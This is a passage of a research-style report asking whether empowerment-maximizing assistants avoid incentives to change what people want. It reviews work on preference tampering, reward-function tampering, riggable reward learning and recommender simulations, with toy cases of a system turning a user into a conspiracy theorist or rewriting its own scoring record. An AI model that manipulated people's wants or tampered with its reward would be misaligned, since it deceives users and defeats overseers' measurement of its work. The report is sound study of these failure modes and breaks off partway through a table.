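# Do assistants that maximize human empowerment avoid the incentive to change what people want?

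## Two kinds of assistant, and what it means to have an incentive to change someone

A reward-inferring assistant estimates what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, then acts to score well on that estimate. An empowerment assistant acts to raise the person's empowerment, a measure, in bits, of how much their actions can determine what happens later, without estimating what they want. Part of the interest in empowerment comes from the worry that a reward-inferring assistant whose score rises when a person is satisfied can raise it by making the person easier to satisfy. Whether empowerment removes that possibility is a question about incentives, and "incentive" has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in ordinary speech.

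### One person, two assistants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Suppose engineers had trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than urging her to keep good habits. It would then score highest by ignoring her original request and supporting the unhealthy eating. Alice would end up sincerely satisfied, though she might have been appalled by this outcome when she made the original request.

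An empowerment assistant for the same Alice (this report's extension of the example) would score higher when more of what happens depends on what she does, regardless of whether she prefers salad or burgers. It might keep the kitchen stocked with a range of food, find shops that deliver late, and clear her calendar so that she could get to either the gym or the restaurant.

The reward-inferring design is based on a formal model called the assistance game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a person and a robot acting in a shared environment to maximize a joint reward that only the person knows. The robot has to infer the reward while pursuing it. The paper treats methods that train chatbots on people's preference ratings as special cases in which the person's actions only give the system information about the reward.

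*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) contrasts the two designs and compares the empowering one to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter and does not prescribe a best outcome. Its case against inferring people's goals is mostly practical. People may pursue their goals badly, not know them, or change them, and a system that optimizes a slightly wrong estimate can do real harm. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and design a system that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It models how people would behave for each goal they might have and how the world responds, and its objective rewards people's ability to attain a wide variety of possible goals.

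### Scores, policies and bits

Both designs use the Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as what is in Alice's fridge and which messages she has sent. An *action* is something the assistant or the person can do in that state, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A *reward* is a number that the system receives at each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total. In a typical news recommender, as described in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), the state holds a record of the user's recent clicks, the action is an article, and the reward is a click or a like.

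Rewards that come later usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 percent of its value; with γ = 0.99, it keeps about 90 percent (own arithmetic). At γ = 0 the system is *myopic*: only the present step's reward counts. The choice of γ affects the incentive to change a person, because doing so often lowers reward now and raises it later.

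The definition of empowerment also uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose Alice sets a lamp's switch up or down at random, with equal probability. If the switch always works, an observer who sees only the switch knows whether the lamp is on. This answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, so the mutual information between the switch and the lamp is 1 bit. If the wire has been cut, the switch's position gives no information about the lamp, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

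In symbols, it is the average of log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], where p(s′ | a) is the probability of the outcome s′ once Alice has taken action a, and p(s′) is its probability before anyone knows which action she took. For the working switch, the ratio is 1 divided by ½, or 2, and its logarithm is 1. For the dead switch, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A faulty switch that works three times in four gives 0.19 bits, much less than three quarters of a bit. (The switch figures were calculated for this report.) Heitzig and Potham measure power differently, by adding up how reliably a person could attain each possible goal, but the scale agrees in the simple case. Someone who can bring about any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, so 1 bit for two goals and 3 for eight.

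The mutual information between Alice's action and the lamp's state depends on her behavior as well as on the wiring. If she never touches a switch that works perfectly, the mutual information is 0, because her action never varies. Capacity-based empowerment avoids this by using the distribution of actions that maximizes the mutual information, regardless of what she would actually do, while effective empowerment uses the way she actually behaves alongside the assistant.

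### Present, revealed, pursued

An incentive in a machine-learning system is a relation between a behaviour and a score, and does not imply that the system has desires or plans. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three grades of incentive. An incentive is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the trained system performs the behaviour.

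Krueger and colleagues give the example of a content recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Some users are harder to predict than others, and driving them away would improve the score, so the incentive to do it is present. The incentive stays hidden if the training algorithm is myopic and doesn't account for how recommendations affect who comes back. Suppose an outer loop then runs several copies of the recommender, compares them after a period of use and replaces the worst with copies of the best. Changes in the audience now influence which copies survive, and this can reveal the incentive even though the score is calculated the same way. The system may still not act on it, for example because predicting which articles will drive people away is too hard. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in a system's inputs, such as its users' interests, caused by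 the system's own behaviour.

Analysing the score can establish that an incentive is present, but only observing a trained system can establish that the system pursues it. If the behaviour never appears, the incentive may be absent, the training method may hide it, or the system may have been too weak, had too little data, or avoided the behaviour by chance. By the same reasoning (our inference), an experiment in which an empowerment assistant leaves people's wants alone would not establish that it had no incentive to change them.

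Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define an incentive much as Krueger and colleagues do: a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. They add that the whole training setup matters, not only the reward. For example, a language model can learn to manipulate by imitating manipulative writing from the internet in its training data.

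### The graph test

A more exact tool comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of decisions, facts and scores whose arrows show what affects what. The smallest diagram relevant to assistants has three nodes:

assistant's action → what the person wants → score

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its decision can change its score by way of that variable. The formal definition starts with a system that follows an optimal policy. It then replaces the person's wants with the wants they would have had if the system had taken some other action *d*, and leaves everything else as it was. If this substitution changes the expected score for every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the person's wants.

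Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that shows either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks. If the user would click on the usual post at a different rate while holding the opinions that another post would have produced, the recommender can influence clicks by changing opinions. For example, it might gain clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions, if an emotional user is easier to predict.

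Using the graph doesn't require estimating these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. "Admits" means that some choice of numbers would produce the incentive, though the actual numbers may not. The test can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't confirm that a design has one or measure how strong it is. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a system has an *instrumental goal* of moving someone's interests in a certain direction only if the path exists and a move in that direction raises the expected reward.

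The answer also depends on the choices of whoever draws the diagram. Carroll and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that it is often unclear where to draw the line between a person's preferences and their beliefs, or even between the person and the AI system, and that a system's learned model of the world may contain no such boundaries.

### Ability and accident

A system's score can depend on something the system has no way to influence. In the recommender diagram, the system would score higher if it could choose the opinions users held before they saw any posts, but its recommendations can't change those earlier opinions. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the value of controlling a variable from the possibility of controlling it, and an instrumental control incentive requires both.

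An assistant can also have the ability to influence people even when doing so would not raise its score. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which has learned one user's values, biases and emotional weak points could tailor its persuasion to that user far more closely than advertising can. An assistant that never builds such a profile may well be worse at manipulation, but its incentive to manipulate is unchanged (this report's inference). In practice, ability and incentive interact. A system that can hardly affect people will usually gain nothing by trying, as Carroll and colleagues observe in the 2023 paper, whereas one that can influence them easily will often have an incentive to, because its reward tends to depend on what people do.

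An assistant can also change what people want by accident. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that interaction with an intelligent system can alter what people want intentionally or "as a byproduct of optimization". Suppose that Alice's well-stocked kitchen gives her a taste for cooking, and that her score-keeping assistant gains nothing from this change. The graph test does not count such side effects. Krueger and colleagues state that removing an incentive to change someone's preferences does not prohibit changing them, nor does it create an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive to having one that preserves preferences, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

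Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, define the incentive differently. On their definition, a score creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it makes the person's wants develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. A change in wants counts even if it is only a side effect, as long as no best policy avoids it. Their example is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that judges every outcome by Derek's initial ambition will encourage him to write, and once he lives as a poet he is averse to it. The best-scoring policy therefore changes his wants, even though his later wants never enter the score.

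### The argument for empowerment

Proponents of empowerment come close to claiming that it escapes the problem. Ellis and colleagues note that optimizing human preferences may lead to manipulation, and offer empowerment as an alternative that does not align assistance to a set of preferences. Neither they nor the other works cited here set the reasoning out in steps. Reconstructed, it runs:

1. An assistant has an incentive to change what a person wants only if its score depends on what the person wants.
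2. A reward-inferring assistant's score does depend on it.
3. An empowerment score does not.
4. So an empowerment assistant has no incentive to change what the person wants.

Premise (1) follows from Everitt and colleagues' theorem if "depends" means that some directed path runs from the person's wants to the score. But the premise fails on the broader definition that counts Derek's case, a problem that "Ways to remove the incentive, and whether influence can be sorted into good and bad" returns to. "How an assistant scored on a person's wants can gain by changing them" covers premise (2), and the sections on recommender simulations and on language models trained on human approval then examine whether trained systems pursue the incentive.

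The argument depends most on premise (3), and the absence of an estimate of what the person wants is not enough to establish it. The recommenders that Kasirzadeh and Evans analyse usually contain no explicit model of the user's interests, but those interests still affect the reward, because the reward is clicks and interests affect what users click. An empowerment score could likewise depend on wants indirectly, through what people do. "The case that empowerment escapes, and where it first fails" examines the premise for capacity-based empowerment, and "Empowerment measured on how people actually behave" examines it for effective empowerment. "Whether the person's mind counts as part of the world being controlled" considers whether the premise holds when the person's wants are themselves among the outcomes that the score covers. The conclusion, (4), is also a prediction about trained systems,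 and "What the experiments with empowerment assistants have tested" compares it with the experimental record.

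## How an assistant scored on a person's wants can gain by changing them

Premise (2), that a reward-inferring assistant's score depends on what the person wants, holds most clearly in the assistance game, where the robot receives the same reward as the person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's aims with a person's. But the robot has no incentive to change what the person wants, because the rules don't allow those wants to change.

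### A reward that cannot change

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state *s* and a reward parameter θ, which encodes what the person wants. Only the person sees θ, but the robot has a probability for each possible value. At every step the person and the robot each act, and both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the robot's. A transition rule, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), then gives the probability of each next state. The rule doesn't update θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward parameters "static", meaning that θ keeps its starting value throughout the game.

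In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If the person cares only about paperclips (θ = 1), the robot can score 90. If the person values both equally (θ = ½), it can score only 50, by making 50 of each. The robot would gain 40 (own arithmetic) if it could turn someone who values both equally into someone who cares only about paperclips. But no action in the game changes θ, and the robot can only learn it from what the person makes and then choose what to make.

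In a causal influence diagram, an arrow runs from θ, the person's wants, to the score, but no arrow runs from the robot's action to θ. The robot therefore has no instrumental control incentive over θ, even though its score depends on θ, as premise (2) says. This is consistent with premise (1), which makes dependence necessary for an incentive but not sufficient.

In some recent versions of the game, the assistant still cannot affect θ. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ differ from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person has a single objective from the start.

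Real people's wants change, partly in response to the systems they use. If an engineer derives a training method from the assistance game and applies it to such people, the game's rules don't guarantee that the trained system will have no incentive to change what they want (this report's inference). Whether the system can gain by changing someone will depend on whose evaluations the score uses and what time they come from.

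### When wants can move

Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward parameter with one that can change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has states, actions, a set of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R_θ for each parameter. The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), lets the system's action *a* affect the person's next wants, θ′, as well as the next state. They take θ to cover everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.

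This small change leaves the total reward undefined. A person may evaluate the same event differently before and after a change of mind, so someone has to decide which evaluation counts. Treating θ as part of the state and writing a single reward function that takes it into account still makes this decision, at least on the most straightforward reading. As Carroll and colleagues point out, that reading scores each moment by the wants the person has at that moment. Scoring this way can reward the assistant for influencing those wants.

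In an example made up for this report, a person can request tea or coffee, and asks for whichever they want. A request for tea succeeds 9 times in 10, but a request for coffee succeeds only 5 times in 10 because the coffee machine is unreliable. The person initially wants coffee. The assistant cannot repair the machine, but before the person asks, it can make them want tea instead. The assistant scores 1 if the person gets the drink that counts as wanted, and 0 otherwise.

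- Scored on the wants the person has when the drink arrives, the assistant expects 0.5 if it leaves them alone and 0.9 if it turns them to tea. It gains 0.4.
- Scored on the person's original wants, only coffee counts. The best chance of getting coffee is still 0.5, so the assistant gains nothing by turning them to tea, and it loses if they then ask for tea.

The whole gain of 0.4 comes from replacing a want that is hard to satisfy with one that is easy, since the drinks service works no better than before. We call this *preference tampering*, which means changing what a person wants because the change raises the system's score.

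Persuasion usually takes time, which the example leaves out. Suppose the assistant spends the first morning persuading, the person gets no drink that day, and the persuasion works from then on. Over two mornings, the assistant's expected score is 0.9 if it persuades and 1.0 if it doesn't. Over three, it is 1.8 if it persuades and 1.5 if it doesn't. If the mornings continue indefinitely and the assistant applies a discount factor γ, persuading scores higher whenever 0.9γ > 0.5, or γ is above about 0.56. These figures were calculated for this report. A myopic assistant, with γ = 0, would leave the person's taste alone.

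Carroll and colleagues give a less innocent case with the same structure. At each step, a system can do nothing, which Bob values at 10, or expose him to a conspiracy theory, which he initially values at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100. Over two steps, repeated exposure scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20, but over three steps, exposure scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30 (own arithmetic from their figures). With three or more steps, if each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time, the best policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

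They also prove a general result for settings with two possible sets of wants and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could ever earn without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy influences the person's wants. The tea-and-coffee example meets this condition if each success rate is treated as the reward, since 0.9 is greater than 0.5. The result applies even when the designer is careful and well-meaning, because it depends only on whether the person can be changed into someone easier to please.

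### Which wants should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts. The objective that fails Bob scores each moment by the person's *current wants*. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because a click records how the user feels when they click.

Scoring everything by the person's *final wants* gives the system even more freedom to influence them, because the evaluations of their earlier selves no longer count, though the approach has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight. In Bob's case, the system now gains from influencing him even over a single step. He would have valued the exposure at −100 beforehand, but the system counts it as 100 because it uses the wants he has afterward. Carroll and colleagues note that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings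 resembles this objective, since raters judge a response after reading it.

The natural alternative is to score the assistant on the person's *initial wants*. This removes the incentive to change the wants of a coffee drinker who would otherwise go on wanting coffee, but not those of one whose taste would drift to tea by itself. Later wants don't count directly in this score, but they still affect it through what the person asks for. Someone who has come to want tea will ask for tea, which is a poor way to get coffee, so the assistant can gain up to 0.5 per morning by keeping them on coffee (own extension of the example).

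Carroll and colleagues call this problem *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wants, the policy that best satisfies those wants keeps him one, and would convert him back if he recovered. Relearning his wants later may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same. They also describe Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial wants would likely encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

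An assistant scored on a person's initial wants can also gain by changing what the person wants, as with Derek, the would-be poet from the previous section. Once Derek is a poet, he values that life at −10 per step, but the assistant still scores highest by encouraging him to continue. An assistant scored on current wants would leave Derek alone, but it would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring on initial wants avoids this if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, so neither objective gives an acceptable result in both cases.

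Two other objectives depend on how a person's wants would have developed if the system had done nothing. The first, *natural shifts*, scores each moment by the wants the person would have had by then. This allows for ordinary growing up and changing one's mind, but not for helping the person improve beyond that. It still pushes Derek into poetry, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. The second scores each moment by the person's current wants and permits only policies that leave the development of those wants exactly as it would have been. This eliminates influence by definition, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it makes doing nothing the only optimal policy. *Constructive Alignment* has a looser version of this idea, which lets the system move a person's preferences by a limited amount relative to a baseline.

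A designer could instead choose one set of wants as the correct one and score everything by it. This *privileged* objective depends on someone choosing well, and even a good choice can reward moving the person away from the chosen wants, for the same reason that scoring by Derek's initial ambition does. A *myopic* objective removes the reward for slow persuasion, but it makes the system less capable and still rewards influence that raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, and a myopic recommender gives no weight to the later loss.

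The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call *ParetoUD*, compares every policy with doing nothing. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of wants the person could come to have. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that no other can improve on by some wants without being worse by others. Turning the coffee drinker to tea would fail, because it leaves them worse off by the standard of someone who wants coffee. Repairing the coffee machine would pass by both standards if it didn't make the tea worse (this report's application). When the person's possible wants conflict sharply, the objective leaves the system with little or nothing it can do, and in Bob's case only inaction qualifies.

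Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose themselves, so the examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer already knows every set of wants a person could have and how the system's actions affect them. A real designer would have to estimate both, and would still have to choose an objective. The section "Ways to remove the incentive, and whether influence can be sorted into good and bad" discusses which of these drawbacks might be acceptable.

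### Changing the score instead of the person

A system can also raise its score without changing what anyone wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward function a designer intends from the one a computer implements. *Reward-function tampering* means influencing the implemented function in a way that breaks its connection to the intended one.

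In their example, a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designer intends it to collect diamonds, but the implemented reward function initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. A user standing in the grid corrects the function if the system walks past. Two other squares hold the reward settings for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on a square flips its setting between −1 and +1. A system that maximizes the reward it observes will set both to +1 and then collect everything. It gets a high reward, but the user still wants only diamonds.

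The same thing could happen with tea and coffee (own extension). Suppose the assistant computes its score from a record it keeps of which drink the person wants. If it changes the entry from "coffee" to "tea" and makes the request itself, its expected score is 0.9. If it can rewrite the scoring program to count every outcome as a success, it scores 1. The person still wants coffee and may not know why they keep getting tea.

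The assistance game avoids this problem in principle. Everitt and colleagues classify it as *direct learning*, in which the robot's objective is the intended reward itself. The robot never observes that reward, and everything the person does or says is only evidence about it, so altering the evidence doesn't alter the reward. Under certain assumptions, a direct learner's only possible incentive regarding the evidence is to make it more informative. That incentive can still lead to bad behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that forcefully interrogates a user to learn more about their preferences.

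The result from Everitt and colleagues depends on several assumptions. The evidence must affect the world only through the system's own later actions, and it must carry no information about how the world will develop. The designer also has to specify how evidence relates to wants, because the system never observes the intended reward and so can't check that relation itself. A common choice is to treat people as roughly rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones, but Everitt and colleagues note that this doesn't describe data the system has corrupted. They also assume one fixed intended task. Their result therefore shows that a direct learner has no incentive to falsify evidence about an unchanging want, but it doesn't cover a person whose wants the system can change (this report's inference).

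### Steering what the system learns

An assistant can also gain by choosing which evidence to collect, without changing the person or altering the record. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while acting to maximize it. It describes a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each candidate reward function for each complete history of actions and observations. The system's actions are part of that history, so they can affect what it learns.

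In the main example, a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Then the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask, and scores higher by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, meaning that the policy affects the expected reward function that comes out of it. The child may even accept a certain loss to get the easier reward function. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still does best by asking her, scoring 9 instead of 1, although the penalty lowers the score whichever career is right.

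If both parents are certain to agree, by contrast, asking either of them only reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is then *uninfluenceable*, because the reward function depends on the environment alone. A process has the weaker property of being *unriggable* if its expected result is the same under every policy, but this gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins. White's victory and black's victory are still equally likely to be the goal, so the process is unriggable. But the system now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

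Armstrong and colleagues trained simple systems on a version of the career example, in a grid of twelve squares with a pile of money, a stethoscope and the two parents. They used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. They took the mother's answer as the correct one. When both parents would have said "doctor", the system learned to go straight to the money without asking either of them. Until it asked, its learning rule treated the careers as equally likely, and half of 10 is more than all of 1. It estimated its score at 4.9, but by the correct reward it earned −0.1. When the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor", the system detoured to collect the mother's answer before going to the money, and earned 9.5. A system that could count the mother's answer without hearing it could have gone directly to the money and earned 9.9. In the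 terms introduced earlier, these systems *pursued* the incentive, though only in a very small world and with a learning rule designed to show the problem.

The parents' opinions never change in this example. Similarly, an assistant might ask our coffee drinker only in the evening what they like, when the answer is usually "tea", and treat that answer as settled (own extension). It would then expect a score of 0.9 by its own estimate, although the person would still like coffee in the morning as much as before. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This would be a problem for designers who want people to be able to correct a system's mistakes.

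### Which of these depend on reward inference

Steering means influencing what a system concludes when it turns evidence into a reward function, so it requires reward inference. So does tampering with a learned estimate of what someone wants. An empowerment assistant keeps no such estimate, and abandoning reward inference therefore does remove both incentives (this report's inference).

A system can tamper with its score without changing what anyone wants. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable system might use the bug to set its own score, even though the game's score doesn't depend on inferring anyone's wants. An empowerment score is also computed, so a system able to rewrite that computation could gain by doing so. Everitt and colleagues leave *intrinsic objectives*, a class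 that usually includes empowerment, for future work.

Changing the person doesn't require reward inference either, only that the person's later responses affect the score, that their wants affect those responses, and that the system's actions can affect their wants. An assistant that estimates current wants and tries to satisfy them meets these conditions, and so do the recommenders in the previous section, which only count clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for a recommender that shifts users' opinions to gain more engagement later. They treat users' hidden interests as part of the environment rather than the reward function, and argue that existing remedies for reward tampering therefore fail to prevent user tampering.

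Everitt and colleagues suggest that a social media algorithm that influences its users' emotions to get more "likes", if such algorithms exist, would be an example of reward tampering. They reason that the intended task is to serve useful content, and that the user's reaction is part of the mechanism that measures it. Whether or not this counts as reward tampering, the incentive exists because the score depends on the user's later reactions. An empowerment assistant avoids it only if its own score stays the same when a person comes to want something else and starts to act differently.

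## What the recommender simulations showed

Most recommender systems are scored on what users do and never estimate what users want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. In the internet forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) called this claim bold and surprising. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers tested Russell's claim on simulated users.

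### Unit tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues started with the learning algorithm. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Such a shift can be good. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own data, because drivers who hear it crash less often. The problem arises when a learner improves its score through a shift that its designers didn't intend it to use.

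To find out which algorithms do this, they built two "unit tests", which are environments simple enough that a learner able to discover the incentive should also act on it. In each, a learner can score well in the intended way or in a hidden way, which gives up some score now to make later steps easier. A learner fails if it uses the hidden way.

One test has no users. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers and loses points equal to the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected loss at that step. But if the learner's prediction for one of the numbers is above 0.5, the other number stops varying at the next step, which makes it perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss at the current step and removes the other number's variance from the loss at the next, so it reduces the total whenever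 that variance is more than 0.25 (own arithmetic).

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by ½ immediately and raises it by 1 at the next step. A learner that always defects gets −½ per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which means that only immediate reward should count, so the learner should defect every time. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it stands for any investment in changing the future, such as spending a morning turning a coffee drinker into a tea drinker.

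Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the reward and the discount factor had not changed. Failures were more common when the population was larger and the learners were compared more often.

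Selection between learners explains much of this. In the dilemma, the outer loop compares learners by their reward at the last step of each interval. A learner that consistently cooperates earns 0 at that step and one that consistently defects earns −½, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Each learner's own updates, however, push it toward defecting. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the population method with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval, learners again cooperated, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

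Population-based training caused failures even with one-step intervals, so looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the method also picks up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and is therefore receiving the benefit of that earlier choice. They found the same effect in Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. If both previous actions were equally likely, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −½ (own arithmetic). But when an agent mostly repeats itself, cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −½. The two options can then look equally good. The Q-learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but this result needed a contrived starting point, without which the learner always ended up defecting.

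These failures matter for the myopic objective from the previous section because setting γ to 0 makes the score myopic, but not necessarily the whole training process. A company that runs several versions of a recommender for a few weeks and keeps the most successful one applies a similar kind of selection (this report's inference).

Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward now for a later benefit has moved to another copy by the time the benefit arrives. The next learner gets it instead, so the selection step no longer favours the one that gave up the reward. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of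 the time.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next built a simple model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article, and their interest in that kind of article grows. This growing interest represents the *illusory truth effect*, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

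The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article each type of user will click. The outer loop selects for prediction accuracy, and clicks are not rewarded directly. Accuracy can improve without any change in what users want, because the network has learned more about them or because the hard-to-predict users have left. It can also improve because the remaining users have developed narrower interests, which does change what they want.

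With population-based training, accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than about 60 percent accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

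Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners can pick up on the incentive. But the threshold is hard to interpret because the shift also raises accuracy, since an audience with only one type of user is easier to predict (this report's observation).

Context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift when combined with population-based training, and without that training it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the site start with identical audiences, but those audiences become different over time, so a recommender moved to another copy has to serve users who need different treatment. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for such an environment.

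### Opinions outside the reward function

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021, published 2023) objected that these experiments did not use the kind of algorithm that recent recommenders use. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize rewards over a long sequence of recommendations. They first asked what a diagram of the problem must contain.

They describe two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two students are identical, but they will probably respond differently to an article about federal politics. A diagram that includes only the recommender's records therefore leaves something out. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θᵀ, for the interests and opinions that the records don't capture.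 They also draw an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later opinions, since what people read can change what interests them. The result contains this path:

recommendation → user's later opinions → later clicks → reward

By the graph test, the recommender can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions of user tampering, which separate the possibility from the behaviour:

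- User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can change the user's opinions at some point and some such change would raise its expected reward.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

The second definition compares two training runs that differ only in whether users can be influenced. It does not require the influence to be harmful. On this report's reading, a recommender that learned to avoid an article because it would put the user off news altogether would also count.

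Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward-function tampering. When the user's opinions change, the recommender's reward rule, such as one point per click, stays the same, but the probability that a given article leads to a click changes. That probability is part of the transition rule, so they call user tampering a form of *transition tampering*.

Several remedies for reward-function tampering, including direct learning, assume that the hidden standard the system should serve doesn't affect the next state of the world. In a recommender, the next state includes a record of clicks, which depend on the user's opinions. A designer could satisfy the assumption by deleting that record, but then the system would have nothing to learn from.

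One remedy that carries over in principle is to build a model of the user's interests and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts, rather than the clicks it actually gets. The recommender would then earn nothing extra by changing the user. But if the user independently develops an interest in politics, a recommender that relies on the old model will keep showing them too little of it. Updating the model from the user's clicks would also pick up changes the recommender caused, so the designer needs some way to tell those from independent changes. This is a version of the lock-in problem that arises when an assistant is scored on someone's initial wants.

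### Profile, polarize, satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see whether it would exploit user tampering. It makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.999. Its state records how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user has clicked. Each user has a hidden probability of clicking on an article from each source.

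| Simulated user | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

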